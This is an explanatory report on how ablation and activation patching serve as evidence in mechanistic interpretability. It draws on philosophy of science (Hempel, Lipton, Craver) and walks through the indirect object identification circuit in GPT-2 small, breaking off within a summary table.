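# Explanation and evidence in interpretability: what ablation and activation patching can show

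## How ablation and activation patching work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers switch off or replace parts of a network, record how its output changes, and use those changes as evidence for a causal explanation of which part does what. The question throughout this report is when the evidence justifies the explanation.

The two usual interventions are ablation, which removes the contribution of one part of a model, and activation patching, which replaces that part's values with the ones it had on a different input. Most of the experiments use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, so some background on transformers comes first.

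### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

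Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a head can move information from the position of "Tower" to the position of "in". MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that MLPs often retrieve facts. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all.

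What makes transformers convenient for experiments is that no component overwrites the vector it works on. Each one adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $k$, then after $L$ layers (leaving aside some rescaling) the stream holds

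$$h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_L + m_L).$$

A researcher can therefore remove or replace one term in the sum without changing the rest of the formula. The values of later terms will still change, because later components read the altered stream. The effect on the output combines what the altered component adds directly with the change's downstream effects.

The network's intermediate values, such as $a_k$ and $m_k$, are called activations. They vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Ablation and patching change the activations but not the weights.

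### Measuring the output

Researchers measure a change in the model's behaviour with a number, most commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

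The probability of "Mary", which averaged 49%, is a less suitable metric than the logit difference because it depends on much besides the choice between the two names, such as whether the model predicts a name at all. The logit difference cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names equally. It also suits the additive design. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, points out that a component that always adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the common metrics, but warn that it can also rise because a patch has damaged the network and lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the individual logits too.

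### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that should carry no information about the prompt, then comparing the network's performance with and without the replacement. Variants of ablation differ in the replacement value they use.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes its term from the sum above. But zero is an arbitrary value for the network. Wang and colleagues explain that later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed background level, which zero ablation removes along with the signal. They found the results noisy. The method is still in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports its main experiments with zero ablation and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

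Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as their task sentences but with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information that one name occurs twice. An average over the task sentences themselves would have kept that information, because every one of them repeats a name.

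Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input. The component really produces this value, but it may carry information about the wrong prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain that any of these replacements can hurt performance by deleting what the component conveyed or by "spoofing", which means inserting something misleading. They also propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that reduces performance least. The size of a measured effect can thus depend heavily on the replacement value.

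### Activation patching, step by step

An activation carries many kinds of information at once. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", some activations reflect that the text is English, some that it states a fact about a place, and some that the place is the Colosseum. Ablating a component shows an effect if any of the information it carries matters to the output. Activation patching lets the researcher vary one kind of information and hold the rest constant, by choosing two prompts that differ only in that respect.

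Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". To find out whether some component matters for recalling where a landmark stands, the researcher runs the model three times:

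1. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and note the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one. Everything after that point proceeds as usual from the altered stream.

If the third run gives "Paris", or moves some way towards it, the component's activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks and affects the answer. To see how far the output moved, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the patched run on a scale between the other two. With LD for the logit difference, here "Paris" minus "Rome":

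$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. "Rome" leads by 3.0 on the Colosseum prompt, so the difference there is −3.0. Patching one head raises the difference on the Colosseum prompt to +1.2. The recovery is (1.2 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 4.2 / 7.0 = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

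The score can rise above 1 or fall below 0, so it cannot always be read as a percentage. A patched value of 4.7 would give 1.1, and a value of −3.7 would give −0.1. Barez and colleagues warn of both cases, and also of prompt pairs on which the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ. The denominator is then close to zero, and the score can be very large.

Researchers usually repeat the third run for every component of interest and average the results across many prompt pairs. Patching each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs per pair. In their version of the "Mary and John" task, Zhang and Nanda averaged across 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect.

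Researchers need to choose the corrupted prompt as carefully as the component, because it determines which activations patching can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between it and its Italian translation locates activations that reflect the language, while patching between it and "The Louvre is in" locates those that reflect the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A component that behaves identically on both prompts will score zero, however much the model depends on it. Researchers usually also pick prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

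Papers use several names for activation patching. "Interchange intervention" usually means the same thing, and "causal tracing" often refers to a version that adds random noise to the embeddings instead of using a second prompt.

### Noising and denoising

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the researcher pasted a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether restoring the component's clean signal is enough to bring the behaviour back. In noising, the researcher instead saves the activation from the Colosseum run, pastes it into the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the model still outputs "Paris". This tests whether the behaviour breaks without the component's clean signal.

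Noising and denoising the same head can give different results. Suppose that noising the head from the example lowers the clean logit difference from 4.0 to 2.6. That loss of 1.4 is 0.2 of the 7.0 gap between the clean and corrupted runs, whereas denoising the head recovered 0.6 of the gap. Both results can be correct, perhaps because a second head also carries the landmark, so the clean run loses little when the first is noised.

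Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with a toy network of three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C feeds the output. If C needs the right signal from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs the signal from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other is still clean. A researcher who only noises will therefore overlook components that can substitute for one another, and one who only denoises will overlook components that work only together.

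Their other toy example shows how the word "sufficient" can mislead. A hypothetical network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved value comes from a run in which the head and the embeddings had already done their work. Calling a component "sufficient to restore" the behaviour therefore means that the clean signal passes through it, not that it produces the behaviour unaided.

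In zero and mean ablation, as in noising, researchers change activations in a clean run and check whether the model's performance gets worse. Resample ablation is the same operation as noising when the replacement activations come from the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, mainly because a matched pair of prompts gives researchers more control.

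### From single components to whole networks

Researchers tend to start by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then narrow down to single heads or neurons. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) took the first of these steps in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In one version the names and comments agreed with the code, and in the other two they conflicted with it, for instance because "even" had been changed to "odd". They patched the residual stream of four open-weight models at every layer and token, in both directions between the agreeing and conflicting versions, and measured which patches shifted the predicted output. Most of the effect that patching could recover was at the changed words and at a small set of tokens between those words and the end of the prompt.

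Path patching and attribution patching are two common refinements. Path patching lets the replaced activation reach only chosen later components, which separates a direct influence from one that passes through other components. Wang and colleagues introduced the method, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) extended it to any set of routes through a network in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, which takes much less computation. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that these estimates can mislead where the rest of the network responds to the change in a strongly non-linear way.

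### What one experiment returns

In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of replacing component $S$ on prompt $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ set to } \tilde{h}),$$

and studies of a whole task average this over a set of prompts. $M$ is the metric and $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement value. The researcher chooses both, and chooses the prompts as well. An ablation or patching experiment returns a change in one metric, for one replacement value, over one set of prompts, with the other components in whatever state those prompts put them (which matters when components interact).

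The full result for the invented head is that, on these landmark pairs, restoring its clean output during a corrupted run recovers on average 0.6 of the logit difference between the two cities. No recovery score, however high, would mean that the head stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a behavioural metric over a set of prompts. An ablation that changes a behaviour does not by itself show, in their view, that the behaviour is located only in the ablated part. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports no claim about prompts outside the distribution that produced it.

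## The difference between an explanation and the evidence for it

An explanation of an event tells us why it happened, while the evidence for that explanation gives us reason to believe it. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure explains both. The philosopher Carl Craver makes the same point in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) with a barometer that forecasts sunshine and a rooster whose daily rhythm reliably predicts the sunrise but doesn't help explain it.

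Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) distinguishes two kinds of why-question. People ask an explanation-seeking question when they accept that something happened and want to know what accounts for it, and a reason-seeking question when they want grounds for believing a statement that may be false. For example, someone who hears "he must have died of a heart attack" and asks why wants evidence, such as the man's chest pains that morning. An account of how a blocked artery stops the heart would not give them a reason to believe he died that way.

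Hempel thought that an adequate explanation shows that the event was to be expected, so anyone with independent grounds for accepting the explanation also has grounds for believing that the event occurred. But he thought that good evidence need not explain anything. For example, experiments may strongly support the claim that a chemical inhibits the growth of cancer cells without showing why it does.

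A single observation can be both the thing explained and the evidence for the explanation. Light from a star moving away from the earth is shifted towards the red end of the spectrum. The star's recession explains the red shift, and the red shift may be an astronomer's main reason for believing that the star is receding. Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, thinks such explanations are common in science and uses Hempel's term for them, "self-evidencing". The astronomer's reasoning isn't circular, though it may look so, because she has measured the red shift and doesn't use the recession to prove that it exists.

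How strongly an observation supports an explanation depends on background theory. In Hempel's example, the observation is a set of dark lines in a star's spectrum, and the explanation is that the star's atmosphere contains elements such as hydrogen and calcium, which absorb light at those wavelengths. If accepted physics implies that the lines appear only when those elements are present, the lines are strong evidence for them. Without such a theory, the explanation could fit the lines well and still be poorly supported.

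### Possible and actual explanations

A false account can meet every requirement for an explanation except truth. Chemists once held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston does not exist, but if it did, it would explain some of what happens in combustion. Hempel called such accounts potential explanations.

Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) defines a deductive-nomological explanation as an argument that deduces an event from general laws and particular circumstances. An argument of this form is a potential explanation, whether or not its premises are true. It is more or less well confirmed depending on how strongly the evidence supports the premises, and it is a true explanation if they are true. Hempel and Oppenheim had required the premises to be true in *The Logic of Explanation* (1948). They argued that if strong confirmation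 were enough, an account could be a correct explanation for some years and then stop being one when contrary evidence turned up, whereas people ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

Hempel's requirement of general laws has held up less well than his distinction between potential and true explanations. Lipton writes that Hempel's model has many flaws, and Craver describes several decades of attacks on it by philosophers who think that explaining something means describing its causes or its mechanism. A mechanism, in their sense, is a set of parts whose organised activities produce the phenomenon. Hempel's distinction also applies to mechanisms. Craver calls a description of parts that might produce the phenomenon a how-possibly model, and a description of the parts that do produce it a how-actually model. For example, a slide rule multiplies numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic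 scales, but most people do not multiply that way.

Early work on protein synthesis shows that a how-possibly model can look convincing. Biologists in the 1950s wanted to know how a cell puts amino acids in the right order to make a particular protein. The physicist George Gamow proposed that they fit into "holes" along the DNA double helix. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. The bases around each hole would determine its shape, each kind of amino acid would drop into the holes that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, call this schema plausible. Its parts and activities could have produced the right result, and it agreed with the evidence about RNA.

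The idea that proteins take shape in holes in ribosomal RNA was wrong. In 1958 Belozersky and Spirin reported that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while ribosomal RNA hardly differs at all. Holes of nearly the same shape could not produce such different proteins. Machamer, Darden and Craver conclude that a description of a mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible whether or not the description is correct. Feeling that we understand a phenomenon is therefore not evidence that we have the right mechanism.

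### Choosing the best available explanation

Scientists nonetheless treat the quality of an explanation as a reason to believe it. Gilbert Harman named this practice "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In a passage quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, he describes it as inferring that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other.

Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, an often fatal disease among women who gave birth in his hospital. Bad diet, overcrowding and "epidemic influences" in the district were all possible causes. But nearly all the cases were in one of two maternity wards, and none of these causes could explain the difference. Medical students came straight from performing autopsies to examine women in the first ward, but not in the second. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting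 the patients. This hypothesis also explained why women in the first ward caught the fever before he had the students disinfect their hands, but not afterward.

The "best" explanation can mean the most probable one or the one that would give the most understanding. Lipton calls these the "likeliest" and the "loveliest" explanations. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton proposes that scientists judge a hypothesis more probable because it would, if true, give more understanding, for instance by specifying a mechanism or by accounting precisely for many different observations. He admits that it is unclear why a hypothesis that would give more understanding should be more likely to be true.

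Bas van Fraassen raised what has become the standard objection to inference to the best explanation. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the best of those may be what he called "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, stress that the objection holds even if the best of all possible explanations is usually true. The inference also needs the premise that people have thought of that explanation.

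The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) surveys the replies. Adding "none of the above" to the list guarantees that something on it is true, but that option makes no specific predictions, so nobody can judge how well it explains the evidence. Lipton and Alan Musgrave require the winner to be good enough as well as best, though there is no agreed standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion to the claim that the winner is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. In *There Are No Bad Lots* (2024), Davey argues that van Fraassen refutes only badly formulated versions of the rule. Davey's version requires justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, so it can be applied only at a fairly late stage of inquiry. This condition is the most useful of these for experimental work because it requires researchers to find out what else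 could have produced the result before settling on an explanation.

Even with a longer list, the evidence may fit two incompatible explanations and so not settle which is right. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Either the theory was false or an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and the orbit alone was compatible with both. The discovery of Neptune showed that the cause was a planet. But no experiment can decide between special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, because they make the same predictions. People who prefer relativity do so because it is the better explanation, usually on the ground that it needs no ether. Lipton grants that, in principle, many incompatible theories would have yielded any given set of successful predictions.

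### How mechanistic explanation entered interpretability

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace the word "mechanistic" in the field's name to the philosophical idea of a mechanism. They say interpretability researchers want to explain a model's behaviour by uncovering the organised causal interactions of its parts, as biologists and neuroscientists do with cells and brains. Many different algorithms can perform the same task, so a model's performance doesn't reveal which one it uses. This underdetermination is a common motive for looking inside the model.

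Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies a procedure described by philosophers of mechanism to neural networks. Researchers divide the system into parts and its task into operations (decomposition), work out which part performs which operation (localization), and may then use what they learned to rebuild the whole (recomposition). The resulting explanation resembles a causal narrative, with events at one stage causing events at the next. Rabiza's example of all three steps is a 2021 OpenAI study of a circuit that detects curves in images. The researchers wrote down the algorithm they thought the circuit followed and set out to implement it from scratch in a new network.

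Ablation and patching mostly serve localization, finding the components involved in a behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that such experiments are necessary, because a description of internal structure explains behaviour only once someone has shown that the structure affects it. They require an explanation to identify the components and show that each plays a well-defined causal role. A drop in a score helps identify the components but doesn't by itself establish their roles.

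Suppose that setting the output of an attention head H to zero lowers a model's logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" from 4.0 to 1.5 on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the numbers are invented). The ablation caused the drop, so it adequately explains why this run did so badly. It doesn't explain how the model reaches 4.0 without the ablation. Similarly, taking the battery out of a radio explains why it goes silent, but not how it turns a broadcast into speech. Some philosophers would draw the line between explanation and evidence elsewhere, notably those who follow James Woodward in tying explanation closely to what would happen under interventions.

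At least three stories fit the drop to 1.5:

- H moves the identity of the landmark to the last position, where a later MLP looks up the city.
- An earlier MLP has already looked up the city, and H moves "Paris" itself.
- H has much the same output on every prompt, and later components need that output as a fixed background level.

These are how-possibly explanations, and the ablation doesn't distinguish between them, but other experiments could. If the third is right, mean ablation should do little damage, because it would preserve a fixed background level. Path patching could help to separate the first two, because H's effect has to pass through a later MLP only in the first. Because more experiments could help, the problem is more like Uranus than like the ether. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers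 can read every number in a network exactly, intervene wherever they like and repeat an experiment perfectly. More evidence is harder to get in most other sciences. Even so, experiments on small networks have turned up rival explanations that pass the same tests.

Lipton's account of contrastive explanation helps identify which question an activation patching experiment answers. People often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer gives a cause that made the difference between the two. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Similarly, patching between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum provides evidence about why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not about why it answers with a city at all.

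Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations of how a model could produce its outputs from explanations of how it does. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the model computes at each layer. A slide rule is behaviourally faithful to a person doing multiplication, but it reaches the answer by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition assumes that every model has one ideal explanation to match. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has a single true decomposition, and hold that the best level of description depends on what the researcher wants to do. This disagreement matters less than it may seem to, because an explanation can be false even if several levels of description are acceptable. Accounts of a cell and of its molecules can both be correct, but the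 "holes" account of protein synthesis was false at every level.

### Three ways of confusing the two

Researchers can mistake an effect size for a mechanism. They find that "ablating H removes 2.5 of the 4.0 logits", restate this as "H recalls where landmarks are", and then may call H "the location head". The name adds nothing to the measurement. Saying that ablating H harms recall because H is the location head is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive power. Craver warns about filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which stand for an activity in a mechanism without describing it. These terms are harmless while everyone remembers that they are placeholders, but people who forget this have, he writes, "only an illusion of understanding".

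Coherence can also be used as a substitute for evidence. A story in which one head finds the landmark, a second moves it and a third suppresses the wrong city is coherent, and it is legitimate, up to a point, to count that in its favour. On Lipton's view explanatory virtues do count, and the encyclopedia cites experiments by Igor Douven in which people who gave more weight to them judged more accurately. It also cites studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely the event was, and others in which people grossly overrated simple explanations. Hempel and Oppenheim give an example, which they credit to Edgar Zilsel, of how easy it can be to find a coherent story. Anyone can understand why the people of a heavily bombed town would lose heart, but anyone could also understand it if they became defiant. When an equally convincing story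 could have been told about the opposite result, being convincing gives a story no support. This danger is considerable in a model with 144 heads, where the researcher chooses both which heads to include and what to call their roles.

The third confusion is to count an experiment as a test of a story that was based on its results. Suppose a researcher patches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, picks those whose effects lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and devises a role for each. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about seven heads would pass that threshold whatever the model was doing. The story will fit the patching results because the researcher built it to fit them. Those results are still evidence, as the red shift is evidence of recession, but they could not have contradicted the story. Lipton reports a plausible argument that scientists should give more weight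 to data a hypothesis correctly predicts than to data it was built to accommodate.

The history of the barometer has a good example of the alternative. Evangelista Torricelli explained why a pump can raise water only about 34 feet by supposing that the earth lies under a "sea of air" whose weight holds the water up. Hempel describes two predictions that followed. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury 34/14 feet high, or a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tested this and found that it did. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, and his readings on the way up and down agreed with the prediction. Neither result had helped suggest the hypothesis, and either test could have shown it to be false.

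The same kind of test applies to the explanation that H moves the city to the last position. If this explanation is right, pasting H's activation from "Big Ben is in" into the Eiffel Tower run should raise the logit for "London", even though the researcher never used this pair of landmarks to find H. If the logit doesn't change, that is evidence against the explanation. A rise would support it, but would also support the rival explanation that H moves the identity of the landmark.

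## How one circuit's story was built from patching results

The best-known causal story in mechanistic interpretability is about how GPT-2 small completes the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. Wang and colleagues, of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, first posted it in November 2022. They called the task of picking "Mary" indirect object identification, and traced the model's success at it to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out some behaviour.

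GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still test new methods on this circuit. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the most common benchmark for methods of locating components, and the nearest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used it to score an automatic search, and counted it a success that all nine heads the search found were among the 26. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it to check a result from much larger models, because earlier work had already assigned roles to the heads. GPT-5 can describe the circuit from memory, though its answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. When a method is judged by whether it agrees with this circuit,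 the result is only as well supported as the original evidence for the circuit.

### The task and the proposed algorithm

Each sentence in the task introduces two people and then repeats one of them. The repeated name (John) is the subject and the other (Mary) is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, filled at random with first names, places and objects. They proposed that GPT-2 small completes them with a three-step algorithm:

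1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They matched three main groups of heads to the steps. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

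### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used path patching to find which heads affect them directly. For each head, they replaced its output with the one from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and held every other head's output at its original value. Any change in the logit difference then had to come from the chosen head, either directly or through MLPs.

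Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally work against the right answer.

To find out what the first three heads do, Wang and colleagues looked at where the heads attend. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The closer the match, the more weight the head gives to that position's value vector, which holds the information the head will move. At the end of the sentence, the three heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. Across 500 samples, the weight a head gave to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much the head's output raised that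 name's logit. They also multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the head's output weights, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two opposing heads passed the same test with the sign reversed, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

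Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so they called the four "S-inhibition heads". These heads mostly attend to the second "John".

They could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the four heads' outputs from specially built sentences. When "Mary" and the first "John" had changed places, the repeated name was still right but its position was wrong. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now ranked "John" above "Mary". When the positions were right but the names were random, it fell only to 2.45. With both reversed it was −3.16. A simple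 formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the name information is right, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is random. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

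Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads acting at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John" and were labeled duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word just after it. This matches the behavior of induction heads, already known from other work, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, and another round of path patching found two of those, 2.2 and 4.11. Three more heads with less clear attention patterns were added to the duplicate token and induction groups because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

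Wang and colleagues then tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position information. Patching their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that the two groups together supply the position information, but it doesn't show how much each group contributes.

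Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads through an experiment meant to catch omissions. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They added eight of these as "backup name mover heads" and say the cut-off was arbitrary. Patching one head at a time would have given little reason to look for them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit the group knockouts for this discovery, and also credit the three-name sentences. They calculate that if the comparison sentences had only swapped the two names, noising one head at a time would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

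### Testing the circuit as a whole

The experiments so far concern single links. To test the whole circuit $C$ against the full model $M$, Wang and colleagues defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when they mean-ablated every head outside $C$. They then set three criteria.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. That percentage depends on how the researcher ablates the other heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1. The heads scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. Because $F$ is an average, a circuit can also count as faithful even if it is overconfident on some sentences and underconfident on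 others.

A faithful circuit can also leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, meaning that the circuit and the model should still agree after losing the same heads. In the example, removing the one known circuit leaves the researcher's account with nothing, while the model carries on as before.

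Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. One such subset combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these mixtures and reported them as a failure of the circuit on their hardest test.

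The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ gives a clearly different $F$ from removing $K$ alone. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a lenient threshold. The two weakest backup heads changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

A comparison in the same paper shows how little faithfulness establishes by itself. A smaller circuit, with no negative or backup heads and fewer duplicate token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. It had about half as many heads as the 26-head circuit but was closer to the full model. Random and group knockouts showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

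Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later ran three stricter statistical tests on the circuit in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given sentence, whether knocking out the circuit removes everything relevant to the task, and whether each connection matters more than one added at random. The circuit failed all three. This counts less against the circuit because the only ones to pass all three tests were circuits that people had built into a model by hand, and the published circuits were still far better than random ones.

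Wang and colleagues also tested a new prediction from their story. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" too should make it produce the wrong name more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting the same sentences about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Because the prediction could have failed, this is some of the best evidence in the paper that repetition matters. It is weaker evidence for the algorithm, because step 2, read literally, would now remove both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model was still right about three times in four. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behave differently on them in a way their analysis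 does not cover.

### Comparing the story with its support

The story mixes claims with quite different kinds of support.

| Claim | Experiment | Kind of evidence | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 matter | Path patching to the logits | Intervention | Their direct effect on the output favours "Mary" over "John" |
| They move names | Attention patterns and their correlation with the output; copying test | Observation; reading of the weights | They tend to raise the logit of a name they attend to |
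| They receive a signal from the S-inhibition heads | Path patching to their queries | Intervention | The signal shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary" |
| Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name | Attention on task sentences and random tokens; patching jointly with the induction heads | Observation; intervention on both groups | They attend to earlier copies of a token, and the two groups together carry its position |
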